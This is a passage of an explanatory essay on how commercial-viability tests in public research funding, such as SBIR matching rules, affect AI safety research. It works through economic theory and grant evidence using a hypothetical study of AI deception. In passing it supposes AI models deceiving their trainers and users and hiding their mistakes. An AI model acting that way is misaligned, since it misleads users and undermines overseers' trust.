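# Which AI Safety Research Survives When Public Funding Requires Commercial Viability

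## Public research money and its commercial tests

A commercial-viability test is a rule that makes public research money depend on expected sales, a named buyer or matching private funds. Governments apply such tests in some of the programmes that fund company research, hoping the results will reach users. AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it leads to a product, and this work fits the tests more easily than work that leads to a published finding, which anyone can use without paying.

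Suppose a public funder can afford only one of two projects. A small company offers to build a filter that reads a chatbot's output and blocks dangerous instructions before the user sees them. A group of researchers offers to study how AI models come to deceive the people who train and use them, and to publish everything it learns. The company can name customers, since any bank or hospital that runs a chatbot might want the filter, but the researchers probably can't. Under a commercial-viability test, the funder would choose the filter, and may do so even if its reviewers think the deception study would prevent more harm.

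How much this matters depends on whether another public programme or an AI company funds the study instead, or whether the work never happens. The study is an example of non-commercial safety research, meaning safety research for which funding applicants cannot name a paying customer, private or governmental. Such research is starved if it receives less money than it would if the same public funding had no commercial-viability test.

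The deception study is a serious candidate for the money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research from a list of 105. They judged how much a solution in each area would reduce the risk of severe harm (importance) and whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability). Evaluating deception and related behaviour came third, with 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, but only four people rated it, so the exact rank means little.

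### What AI safety research covers

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what counts as AI safety and proposes defining the field by its aim. Under this definition, a project belongs to AI safety if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition does not depend on whether anyone would pay for the result, so the filter and the deception study both qualify.

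Five examples show the range of AI safety research. Robustness research tests whether a model behaves well on unusual or hostile input. A team might collect the odd phrasings that get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, then retrain the model until they stop working. Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings, for instance to find which internal signals change when it gives a false answer to a question it could have answered correctly. Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Before a release, a laboratory might check whether the model helps a novice break into a computer network. Alignment theory studies when a system would pursue the aims its designers intended, and a typical result is a proof about when a machine has reason to let its operators switch it off. Multi-agent safety research studies how AI systems affect one another, as when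 the pricing programs of rival shops learn to keep prices high although nobody told them to.

Each of these kinds of research can include both commercial and non-commercial projects. A company can sell evaluations to AI developers, while a university group that publishes the same measurements as a public warning has no customer. Alignment theory is perhaps the hardest to sell, but a defence agency might want a particular proof. A commercial-viability test therefore selects individual projects, and its effect on a kind of research depends on how many projects of that kind have a buyer.

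The breadth of the definition also matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines safety research as any work that makes models safer and more reliable, before or after release, including work on bias. Because customers pay for reliability, much more of the field will look commercially viable under this definition than under one limited to, say, deception and loss of control.

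### Five forms of the test

Funders can require commercial promise in several ways, and these differ a good deal in what they cost a project like the deception study.

A rule that only for-profit firms may apply excludes university laboratories and non-profit institutes before anyone reads their proposals. Their researchers can still take part by founding a company, if someone is willing to run it, or by working as a firm's partner.

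A commercialization plan is a softer test. The applicant describes the product, the likely customers and how to reach them, and reviewers weigh the plan alongside the science. A resourceful applicant can usually describe some market, but when reviewers compare proposals, a project with an obvious market has an advantage over one whose market is conjectural.

Under a matching requirement, the recipient must raise a set share of the project's cost from other sources, so describing the market is not enough. A US programme in the 1990s relied on this kind of cost-sharing for dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses.

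Some programmes require a named government user, meaning an official or office that intends to adopt the result. These programmes can fund work that no private firm would buy, provided that some agency recognises that it needs the work and has a budget for it at the right time.

Finally, minimum sales or transition rates apply to the applicant's record. A firm that has won many awards must show that enough of them led to sales or to transition (use of the result by an agency, in an acquisition programme or in a commercial product). New applicants are exempt. The rule burdens small research companies that depend on one grant after another, which are the companies most likely to do safety work that has no customers.

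### How SBIR works

All five forms appear in the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which US agencies fund research at small firms. Congress created it in 1982 to stimulate innovation, use small businesses to meet federal research needs, bring in disadvantaged groups, and increase the private commercialization of federally funded research (Congressional Research Service, *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, 2026). Eleven agencies take part, and any agency with an extramural research budget (money for research done outside the government) of $100 million or more must set aside at least 3.2% of it for SBIR.

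Applicants must generally be for-profit companies with no more than about 500 employees, owned and controlled by US citizens or permanent residents. They respond to either conventional or open topics. In a conventional topic, the agency specifies the problem and firms propose solutions. In an open topic, the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) explains, the firm also chooses the problem. This difference affects the search for a buyer, because an agency that writes a conventional topic has already stated a need.

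The company with the chatbot filter would go through three phases. SBIR pays for a feasibility study in Phase I and development in Phase II. It provides no money for Phase III, the sale or further work, so customers, investors or other government budgets have to pay for it. The law lets an agency that wants to continue the work give the company a contract without a new competition.

Agencies set their own award sizes within limits. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has an SBIR topic for AI, with awards of up to $305,000 over 12 months for Phase I and up to $1.25 million over 24 months for Phase II, according to the OECD policy navigator's entry *NSF SBIR/STTR* (2026). One subtopic, "trustworthy AI", covers fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy, so some safety work fits the programme. NASA's corresponding ceilings are $225,000 and $1,275,000, according to Military & Aerospace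 Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026). Any agency needs approval from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees the programme, to make a Phase II award above $2,153,927, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) 101 Following Re-Authorization*.

These sums are small compared with what some safety research needs. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues judged tractability against a budget of $10 million, roughly six times what NSF pays for both phases together. Even with that budget, they rated eight important areas as intractable, including the detailed study of how models reason internally. The size of an ordinary SBIR award would be an obstacle to work on that scale even without a commercial test.

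The tests become stricter from one phase to the next. SBA's *Policy Directives* set the rules that all agencies must follow. In Phase I, reviewers consider scientific and technical merit "along with its potential for Commercialization". In Phase II, they must again weigh commercial potential, and the directive lists the evidence that can support it: the firm's record of commercializing research, funding commitments from private or other non-SBIR sources, commitments for Phase III, and other indicators. Agencies may not require matching funds for an ordinary Phase I or Phase II award, or use venture-capital investment as a criterion. A firm without outside money therefore remains eligible, but a rival with such money can cite it as evidence of commercial potential.

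Firms that win repeatedly must meet numerical thresholds. SBA's *Performance Benchmark Requirements for Phase I*, an archived page, describes an older benchmark under which a firm with more than 20 Phase I awards had to advance at least a quarter of them to Phase II or be barred from proposing new Phase I projects for a year. A separate commercialization benchmark exempted firms with 15 or fewer Phase II awards in ten years, according to NIH's *Notice of Change to Minimum Performance Standards for SBIR and STTR Applicants*. Congress added stricter standards in 2022 for firms with 50 or more awards, but very few firms failed them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office found 22 firms with that many Phase II awards over a decade, six of which fell short.

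SBA's *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), issued in September and effective 15 November, sets a tougher test for firms with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years. To pass the 2027 assessment, a firm must earn at least 33% of its revenue outside SBIR's Phases I and II. From 2028, the minimum is 50%. SBA gives the example of a company with 30 Phase II awards and revenue of $4 million, of which $800,000 comes from private sales and $400,000 from other government work. Its outside share is 30%, so it fails and cannot propose new projects for a year. Few companies that do AI safety research are likely to have enough Phase II awards for the test to apply.

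### The lapse and the law of April 2026

Congress must periodically renew SBIR, and the program's authority expired on 30 September 2025. Existing awards continued, but agencies stopped issuing solicitations and suspended selecting and funding new awards. The lapse lasted just over six months. It froze billions of dollars, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). A gap that long could damage a small firm between Phase I and Phase II as much as a rejection.

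The U.S. *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (Public Law 119-83), signed on 13 April 2026, revived the programme through 30 September 2031. Its most relevant addition here is the "strategic breakthrough" award of up to $30 million over at most 48 months. The recipient must already have won a Phase II award, must show through market research that its technology is an effective solution, and must match the award by at least 100%. The match can come from new private capital or new government money from outside SBIR's Phases I and II.

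The Department of Defense also requires a senior acquisition official to commit to including the technology in the department's multi-year budget plan. The technology must meet a high-priority need, and at least a fifth of the required match must be new defence money. Matched awards existed before the law. *SpaceWERX Announces 2026.1 STRATFI Initiative Awardees* (Bennet, 2026) reported a round in August 2026 that combined money from government programme offices, private investors and SpaceWERX, an innovation office for military space technology.

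One provision could in principle help safety research. The considerations for choosing recipients include whether a technology area is "undercapitalized by private investment". But a firm in such an area must still find 100% matching funds, which in practice means getting them from another government budget. The deception study would therefore need another agency to provide an equal amount.

The awards are optional for agencies, and the law limits them to 0.50% of an agency's extramural research budget. (The Congressional Research Service describes the limit as 0.5% of SBIR funds, a base about thirty times smaller, but the statute clearly refers to the extramural research budget.) The money comes out of the existing 3.2% minimum for SBIR, so an agency that used its full allowance would move nearly a sixth of that minimum from awards with a lenient commercial test to awards with a strict one.

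### A buyer, public or private

The law counts government use as commercialization, so these requirements are not a demand for private profit. The Volpe Center's *Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Common Definitions*, which repeats SBA's definition for the Department of Transportation, defines commercialization as developing products, processes, technologies or services and delivering them "for sale to or use by the Federal Government or commercial markets". A component that only NASA will ever buy meets this definition, as does an evaluation method that only one defence agency will ever use.

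The definition also counts "use", so an agency need not pay for each copy, and it allows delivery by "the originating party or others". If the deception study included a method for detecting deception and another firm built it into a tool for a federal agency, that would arguably be commercialization in the legal sense. The official definition of research is similarly broad and includes systematic study "directed toward greater knowledge or understanding", but innovation must have "marketable potential".

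The test is therefore whether research has a buyer or user. For safety research, the government is an unusually plausible one, because agencies buy AI systems and have reason to want to know whether those systems deceive. The definition excludes findings that benefit everyone a little but no identifiable office enough for it to adopt them. In practice, it also excludes findings whose users will not appear for five years, because reviewers have to judge commercial potential now.

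### How much money meets the test

Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), SBIR's sister programme, funds joint projects between small firms and research institutions. Agencies with extramural research budgets of $1 billion or more must reserve 0.45% of that money for STTR, and six agencies do. Those six must reserve at least 3.65% for the two programmes combined, while the other five SBIR agencies must reserve at least 3.2% for SBIR alone. The budgets used to calculate these shares exclude research by federal employees in government-run facilities, the Department of Energy's weapons and naval-reactor work, and the intelligence agencies.

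Agencies committed $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through STTR in fiscal 2022, and made more than 6,400 awards in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*. These sums are large, but they are a small share of the agencies' extramural budgets. If agencies set aside only the legal minimum for SBIR, over 96% of those budgets is not subject to its commercial test.

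If Congress abolished both programmes and agencies spread the money in the same proportions as the rest of their extramural research, every field would gain roughly 3.8% (3.65 divided by 96.35). Non-commercial safety research would count as starved under the strict definition, but by too little for anyone in the field to notice. SBIR-style tests would do serious harm only if similar tests, such as matching rules or demands for a government user, governed much of the other public money, or if that money were closed to safety research for some other reason. In the second case, programmes with a commercial test would be the only public funding left.

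### What would count as evidence

A shortage of funds does not by itself show starvation in this sense. O'Brien and colleagues judge test environments for multi-agent systems and independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities to be underfunded relative to the risk. That could be true even if no funder had ever required research to have a buyer.

In a review of the Department of Energy's programmes quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that an emphasis on commercialization could favour projects with short-term prospects over those with longer-term potential. Other experts want the programmes to focus more sharply on commercialization. Neither position measures the effect of that emphasis.

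Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar public funding with and without the commercial test, in different places or periods, and finding a smaller share of non-commercial work under the test. Review records would also help if they showed that proposals with high technical scores were rejected because they had no customer. Besides showing that projects lost grants, the evidence would need to address additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of the grant. If the researchers who failed to win SBIR money did the deception study anyway, they lost time because of the test, but it did the public little harm.

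The claim that commercial tests starve some safety research of funding would be weaker if AI companies paid for this research themselves and published it, if agencies regularly came forward to use it, or if public programmes without a commercial test funded the projects that others reject. In that last case, the test would only change which funder supports a project. Records of how many SBIR firms find a buyer are less direct evidence because they cover only projects that passed the test.

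A count of funded projects can also mislead. The deception study might win an award if it were recast as a project to build a deception detector for corporate chatbots. An award database would then list a safety project that survived the test, even though the plan no longer included the open study of how deception arises.

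## What economic theory predicts about research without a buyer

Economists have long argued that markets supply too little research like the deception study, and that governments should therefore pay for some of it. The classic versions of the argument are Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Both economists were at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and both relied on appropriability, the share of new knowledge's benefit that goes to whoever paid for it.

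### Knowledge that a firm cannot keep

Nelson observed that successful basic research often proves useful in many fields. A firm profits only from the uses within its own business, so it values the research at less than its worth to society. A company with many lines of business captures more of the benefit. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) recounts one of Nelson's examples, in which Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules without a product in mind. The company expected almost any breakthrough in that field to be worth something to it, and the work led to nylon.

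Arrow gave three reasons why firms underinvest in research: it is risky, they cannot keep everything they learn to themselves, and knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it. Firms can't simply insure against the risk, because a researcher whose failures are covered has less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

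The other two reasons concern knowledge itself. The first is that a firm cannot easily charge everyone who benefits from its findings. If its tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, they help every manufacturer that uses the metal for this property, and also a rival who goes on to examine chemically related metals. Arrow wrote that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" for the firm to charge them all. Selling the finding privately is also difficult, because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. The second reason is that passing knowledge on costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone gets it free, but no firm would produce it for profit at that price.

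Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. He concluded that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance research for society to get the right amount. A commercial-viability test applies a profit-and-loss criterion to public funding that was meant to operate without one.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still accepted most of his earlier argument, but he no longer liked to explain universities and public laboratories merely as a remedy for market failure. He had also given up the idea that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. He noted that most modern science belongs to fields defined by practical problems, such as oncology and computer science. The deception study is practical in this sense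 too. It has no buyer because its benefits would go mostly to people who didn't pay for it.

### Safety findings that help competitors

An AI company might discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes from users. If it publishes the finding, every competitor can drop the method within weeks, and the company will have paid for an improvement that gives it no lead. If it keeps the finding secret, it may win customers, but its competitors' models will go on hiding mistakes.

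Such research can fail to happen even when the industry as a whole would profit from it. Suppose the research costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of five companies. It is worth $1.5 million to them together, but no company will pay $1 million to receive $300,000. They could share the cost, but each does best if the other four pay.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, strongly suspects that this problem holds back exploratory AI safety research. Algorithms and other intangible assets spread to competitors more easily than most assets, and a company has to pay for the research before it sells anything. Competition can make the problem worse by leaving each company fewer sales over which to spread that cost. Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, sees a possible remedy in the example of car insurers, who jointly fund an institute that develops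 safety technology and rates vehicles' crash safety. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost much more easily than millions of drivers could. But Trout concedes that insurers rarely cooperate this way.

Even a company with no competitors would have too little reason to invest in safety, because many of the people AI harms are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images that people make with AI without the subject's consent. The images harm the victims, but the company that built the system may lose nothing.

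Companies may still do some safety research under this theory. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of public support for computing, presents the economic claim that without public money there will be some basic research but not enough. Firms do fund exploratory work, for instance to keep up with the latest research or to understand what their rivals are doing. The fact that AI companies publish safety papers therefore doesn't refute the theory by itself.

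### What a matching requirement changes

Let a project cost *c* and be worth *v* to the firm that would carry it out. Without a grant, the firm goes ahead if *v* is at least *c*. With a matching grant, the firm pays only a share *m* of the cost, so it goes ahead if *v* is at least *mc*. The grant therefore changes the firm's decision only if *v* is at least *mc* but less than *c*. Below that range the firm refuses even with the grant, and above it the firm would have done the work anyway.

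In this hypothetical example, three projects each cost 1 and the firm pays half, so *m* = 0.5. Firms pay the same share under the 100% match in SBIR's strategic breakthrough awards. Social value means the benefit to everyone, including the firm.

In a simple example, a firm is considering three projects that each cost 1, and a public grant would pay half the cost of each. A chatbot filter is worth 1.3 to the firm and 2 to society. The firm would build it without help, so the grant only increases its profit. A tool for testing robustness is worth 0.8 to the firm and 3 to society. The firm would lose 0.2 on the tool without the grant but gains 0.3 with it, so it builds the tool. The public spends 0.5, and society gains 2 after subtracting the full cost. An open study of deception is worth 0.1 to the firm and 5 to society. The firm would lose 0.4 on the study even with the grant, so it doesn't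 do the project that society values most.

Changing *m* changes which projects go ahead. The table assumes that the funder gives a grant to every firm that wants one. The last column counts only projects that would not have happened without a grant, and subtracts their full cost.

| Firm's share (*m*) | Projects that go ahead | Public cost | Net social gain due to the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grant) | Filter | 0 | 0 |
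| 0.9 | Filter | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Filter, robustness tool | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Filter, robustness tool | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | All three | 2.7 | 6 |
| 0 | All three | 3.0 | 6 |

Cutting the firm's share from 0.5 to 0.2 costs the public another 0.6 and produces no additional research, because the deception study goes ahead only when the firm pays a tenth or less. At a tenth, the maker of the filter collects 0.9 for work it would have done anyway. A funder who knew each project's value to the firm could get all three for 1.1, by paying nothing for the filter, 0.2 for the tool and 0.9 for the study. But funders rarely know these values, and applicants have reason to exaggerate their commercial prospects when reviewers reward commercial promise and to play them down when reviewers reward need.

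*Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty* (Besanko, Tong and Wu, 2017) shows that a pure matching subsidy can produce the best possible outcome even when the government knows much less than firms do about whether a project is viable. This result holds if only one firm does the research and raising the public money costs the economy nothing extra.

The calculation above suggests why a well-chosen match can work. A project is worthwhile for society if its social value is at least *c*, and for the firm if *v* is at least *mc*. These two conditions coincide when *m* equals the fraction of the social value that the firm captures. That fraction is 0.65 for the filter, about 0.27 for the robustness tool, and 0.02 for the deception study, so no single match rate suits all three.

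Akcigit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from data on French firms between 2000 and 2006. They estimate that firms ignore 68% of the benefits that their basic research brings to other industries. They find that a uniform research subsidy is a poor remedy because it also pays for more applied research, which firms already do too much of. In their model, the best policy covers 49% of the cost of basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. These figures describe whole industries, so they can't be used to set a subsidy rate for AI safety research. Still, they support larger subsidies for work whose benefits spread widely, whereas a commercial-viability test favours work whose benefits the firm can sell.

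### How a project can acquire a buyer

Belenzon and Cioaca point out that government purchases can raise the private value of research when market incentives are weak. Suppose a defence agency offers 0.4 for a method that the deception study would produce. The study is now worth 0.5 to the firm, exactly enough to meet a 50% match. The public pays 0.9, with 0.5 coming through the grant and 0.4 through the agency, which is the same amount it would have paid at *m* = 0.1 without the agency. The match therefore saves no public money, but it adds a second set of officials, who may know better whether the work is useful but can also stop it by declining to pay.

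A liability rule, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, can have a similar effect. Suppose the study costs $1 million and would remove a 1-in-200 chance that a developer's model does $980 million of damage. The expected damage is $4.9 million. A developer liable for all the damage would value the study at $5 million, including the original $0.1 million, and would fund it without a grant.

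A developer with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that. Its expected loss falls to $0.5 million and the study is worth $0.6 million to it, enough to justify paying half the cost but not all of it. With $40 million in assets, the study is worth only $0.3 million to the developer, which refuses even the matching grant. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout notes that for wealthy companies the problem arises only with very large catastrophes, and proposes compulsory insurance so that companies pay for the risk in advance through their premiums. That works only if insurers can see which precautions a company takes. Liability also doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because a developer that fears a lawsuit would still prefer that a competitor pay for the study.

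A firm can raise a project's value to itself more cheaply by keeping the results secret. Suppose secrecy makes the deception study worth 0.6 to the firm, because only the firm can sell models built with the findings, but cuts the social value from 5 to 1.5. The study now passes the 50% test. Society gains 0.5 after costs instead of the 4 it would have gained from open publication. In *Funding Scientific Knowledge*, Gans and Murray distinguish two reasons for public research funding: to support projects that private investors pass over and to get the results disclosed. They argue that funders' rules on selection, disclosure and commercialization affect both. A funder that wants the deception study done in the open would have to require publication, and the study would then fail the test.

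### Proof of viability and need for the grant

In the example, a grant for the filter has no additionality, since it causes no new research, yet the filter would make the best application. Its maker can produce letters from banks, a sales forecast and perhaps an investor. This evidence shows that the project is worth at least *mc* to the firm, as the match requires. But if the evidence is strong enough, it also shows that the project is worth at least *c*, so the firm doesn't need the grant. Stronger proof of commercial viability therefore weakens the case that public money was necessary. US officials and their critics argued in the 1990s about whether firms would have done the work "but for" the government's contribution.

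Matching figures can hide whether public money led to new private spending. The filter and the robustness tool each attract 0.5 of private money for 0.5 of public money, so a funder could report the same success in "leveraging" investment for both. But only the tool's private money is new research spending, because the filter's maker would have spent its share anyway. Jaffe (2002) describes a related difficulty in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*. Funders choose proposals they expect to succeed, so a high success rate among recipients doesn't show that the grants caused the success.

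A Belfer Center chapter on research policy proposes judging whether federal funding is appropriate by distinguishing research that serves many, often unknown, beneficiaries from problem-solving for one identified beneficiary. This standard is nearly the reverse of a commercial test, because a named customer would count against an application for public money.

The tension is weaker for firms that are short of cash. The example has so far assumed that a firm can pay for any project worth more than it costs. Suppose instead that the filter's maker is a start-up with only 0.6 in the bank, and that it can't borrow the rest because lenders can't tell whether its forecasts are honest. The filter is worth 1.3, but the firm can't pay the full cost of 1. If the grant covers half, the firm can pay the other half and the project goes ahead, so a project with commercial promise can also need the money.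 This is probably the best economic defence of a programme such as SBIR. It doesn't apply to the deception study, which would be a bad investment even for a firm with plenty of cash.

### The case for commercial selection

So far the example has also assumed that the funder knows what each project is worth to society. In practice reviewers guess, and researchers have an incentive to encourage a high guess. Suppose a safety study costs 1 and is worth 5 if somebody uses it and nothing if nobody does. The public gains only if more than one in five such studies is used. A programme without a commercial test could easily fall below that rate, whereas a paying customer has at least judged the work useful enough to buy.

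Charles Hitch, also of RAND, made a version of this argument in a comment on Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies competing for US Army Air Corps contracts built prototypes with their own money, and the losers did not get it back. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force chose among drawings and then paid for development, so the companies, in his words, "risk nothing". They gave optimistic estimates of cost and performance, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic. Hitch accepted that new aircraft had become too expensive for a return to the old system, but suggested that some form of risk sharing might help. A matching requirement is one such form, and it resembles what Arrow called coinsurance, in which the insurer covers only part of a loss so that the insured still has a reason to be careful.

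Still, a buyer is imperfect evidence of social value. *Funding a Revolution* describes "business stealing", in which a firm spends heavily on a slightly different product to take a rival's customers. For this reason, a new filter that costs 1 to build might be worth 0.8 to its maker but only 0.3 to society. A 50% grant would lead the firm to build it, leaving society worse off by 0.7.

Research can be useful even when it has no buyer. Azoulay and Li give the examples of the cancer drug Gleevec and the RSA algorithm, which made secure digital signatures practical. Private firms eventually sold both, but both had clearly benefited from public research grants that nobody had earmarked for them. We can't infer from two famous successes how often such grants lead nowhere.

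Some critics would go further and leave the choice of research entirely to the market. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* supports this position with a list of inventions by people outside the relevant industry, including a gyro-compass by an art historian. The list also includes penicillin, which came partly from a university laboratory, and is better evidence about who invents than about who should fund research.

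The scientist Terence Kealey likewise argued against government funding of science. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his work published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, largely accepts his criticism of government attempts to develop commercial products. But it also points to enormous returns from public research in agriculture and medicine that gave private firms knowledge to build on. If the review is right, Kealey's criticism applies more to the filter than to the deception study.

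Another objection is that safety is often part of what customers buy, so much of it needs no public money. Chatbots that invent facts are less useful, and Trout expects companies to work hard on the problem because whoever solves it will gain a large advantage. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice hurts the agencies, so they pay for additional safety training, and competition generally leads them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit of its safety work.

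In Tsoy's model, a modest subsidy to the provider does not change overall safety as long as the agencies do some safety training of their own, because they cut back as the provider does more. A subsidy to the agencies does increase safety. But the model covers only frequent, smaller errors that more training data can reduce, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Trout expects the market to neglect rare disasters, since a company that prevents one gains no clear advantage over its competitors.

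### Which premises are empirical

The condition that *v* must lie between *mc* and *c* follows from arithmetic, but nobody seems to have measured well which real safety projects meet it. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relied on theory and on evidence from other industries. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey records experts' opinions about priorities and doesn't measure what the research is worth to companies.

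Several other premises could be false. Safety findings may be harder for competitors to copy than the theory assumes, if using them takes skills that only the original team has. Courts may or may not hold developers responsible for the harm their models do. Published safety research may go unused, in which case the 5 in the example is far too high. The defence of commercially tested grants depends heavily on whether small firms with viable projects lack cash. If most of them can raise it elsewhere, the grants mainly pay for research that would have happened anyway. Otherwise, the grants may lead to a good deal of new research, though very little of it will resemble the deception study.

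## Natural experiments on what research grants change

The best economic defence of commercially tested grants assumes that promising small firms are short of cash. To check this assumption, an economist has to know what grant winners would have done without the money. That is hard to find out because reviewers try to choose the strongest firms.

Early research on SBIR ran into this problem. The economist Josh Lerner found that firms with SBIR awards grew faster, mainly in regions with plenty of venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for part ownership). Scott Wallsten, another economist, objected that the programme might have picked firms that would have grown anyway, as the National Academies recount in *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*.

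### Comparing firms on either side of the line

A regression discontinuity design compares applicants that narrowly won with applicants that narrowly lost. Suppose reviewers rank ten firms in a competition, and there is only enough money to fund the top two. The second- and third-ranked firms are probably much alike, but only the second gets a grant. A single pair proves little because either firm may be lucky, but luck tends to even out across hundreds of competitions. If the narrow winners then do better than the narrow losers, the grant is the likely reason.

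Economists estimate the difference with an equation such as

*Y* = *a* + *τW* + *f*(*R*) + *c* + *e*

Here *Y* is 1 if the firm later received venture capital and 0 if it didn't, and *W* is 1 if the firm won the grant and 0 if it didn't. *R* is the firm's rank counted from the award line, so the lowest-ranked winner has 1 and the highest-ranked loser has −1. The function *f*(*R*) accounts for any gradual tendency of better-ranked firms to do better. *a* is the baseline, *c* adjusts it for each competition, and *e* is random variation. *τ* is the jump at the award line in a firm's probability of later receiving venture capital.

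The method fails if somebody can move a favoured firm above the funding cutoff. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, argues that this was unlikely at the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition with help from outside experts, but they didn't know in advance how many would win, because a separate office decided that. Howell also checked that narrow winners and narrow losers had similar ages, patents and venture capital funding before the award. Even a valid estimate strictly applies only to firms near the cutoff, and may not hold for a proposal so good that it would win under any rules.

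### Energy start-ups and venture capital

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the department's records for the first large study of this kind on research grants to firms. A Phase I award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10% to 19%, so about nine of every hundred winners found investors because of the grant. A hundred awards cost $15 million, or roughly $1.7 million for each additional firm that attracted venture capital.

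Those nine firms are like a start-up with a promising chatbot filter and too little cash. In the 2014 version of Howell's study, the award helped more when venture capital was scarce. It also helped younger firms more, raising the chance of venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for firms under three years old and by 9.2 points for older ones. Howell treats both results as evidence that the nine firms lacked cash.

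Howell concludes that the money mattered because it paid for prototypes, which let investors see that a technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase I award in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Investors probably didn't treat the award as a government seal of approval, since Howell found that the department's rankings contained almost no information about which firms would succeed, and nearly all of the thirty or so venture capitalists she interviewed doubted that the awards certified anything. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to a European Union programme in *The causal effects of R&D grants*. They also attribute the results to the funding rather than certification, and found the largest gains at younger and smaller firms.

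The energy awards also led to more patents, though the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The National Academies give Howell's published result as an increase of at least 30%, with patents weighted by how often later patents cite them. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, puts it at about 250%.

Clean energy resembles AI safety in that much of its benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it. Everyone benefits when a solar panel reduces emissions, for example. The award had some of its largest effects in young clean energy technologies, and raised a solar firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 25 percentage points. But a solar panel also produces electricity that its owner can sell, so investors mainly needed to learn whether it worked. The same could be true of a tool for testing robustness,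 since AI companies might pay for one that worked. Investors would stay away from the deception study even after a successful pilot, because they would still have nothing to sell.

### The firms that skipped Phase II

A Phase I winner could then apply for a Phase II award of $1 million. Howell found that this much larger sum had little measurable effect, apart from some increase in patents. Her estimates of the effect on venture capital were imprecise, but even the most favourable figure in their range would make Phase II several times less effective per dollar than Phase I.

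Part of the explanation is who applied. In the 2014 version, 37% of Phase I winners didn't apply for Phase II. Of these firms, 19% received venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 9% of those that applied and lost and 8% of those that applied and won. More than half of the firms that received venture capital in those two years never applied for Phase II.

Howell infers adverse selection, meaning that the firms with the best commercial prospects left the programme. She attributes this to the Phase II rules in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors. Founders also told her that the paperwork was often not worth the trouble once they had private money.

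Howell concluded that the department could get better returns by moving money from Phase II to Phase I. In 2012 it spent about $112 million on 111 Phase II awards, which would have paid for almost 750 more Phase I awards. This advice makes sense if grants are meant to support a firm until investors take over. It would hurt projects that no investor will ever take over, because they still need public money after the first nine months. In Howell's data, a firm that kept applying because it did valuable research without a market would look the same as one that did so because its technology was poor.

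The dropouts also matter for the new strategic breakthrough awards, which require an earlier Phase II award and matching money. At the Department of Energy, the firms best able to raise private money tended to skip Phase II. The chance of a much larger award might persuade such firms to stay in the program, but if it doesn't, the agencies will choose from a pool that lacks many of the companies that could raise the matching money.

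### Open and conventional awards at the Air Force

The energy study shows how a grant affects a firm, but all the firms in it faced similar rules. The US Air Force later ran conventional and open SBIR topics at the same time. Conventional topics specified the problem, such as replacing the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while open topics, which began in May 2018, let firms choose it. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

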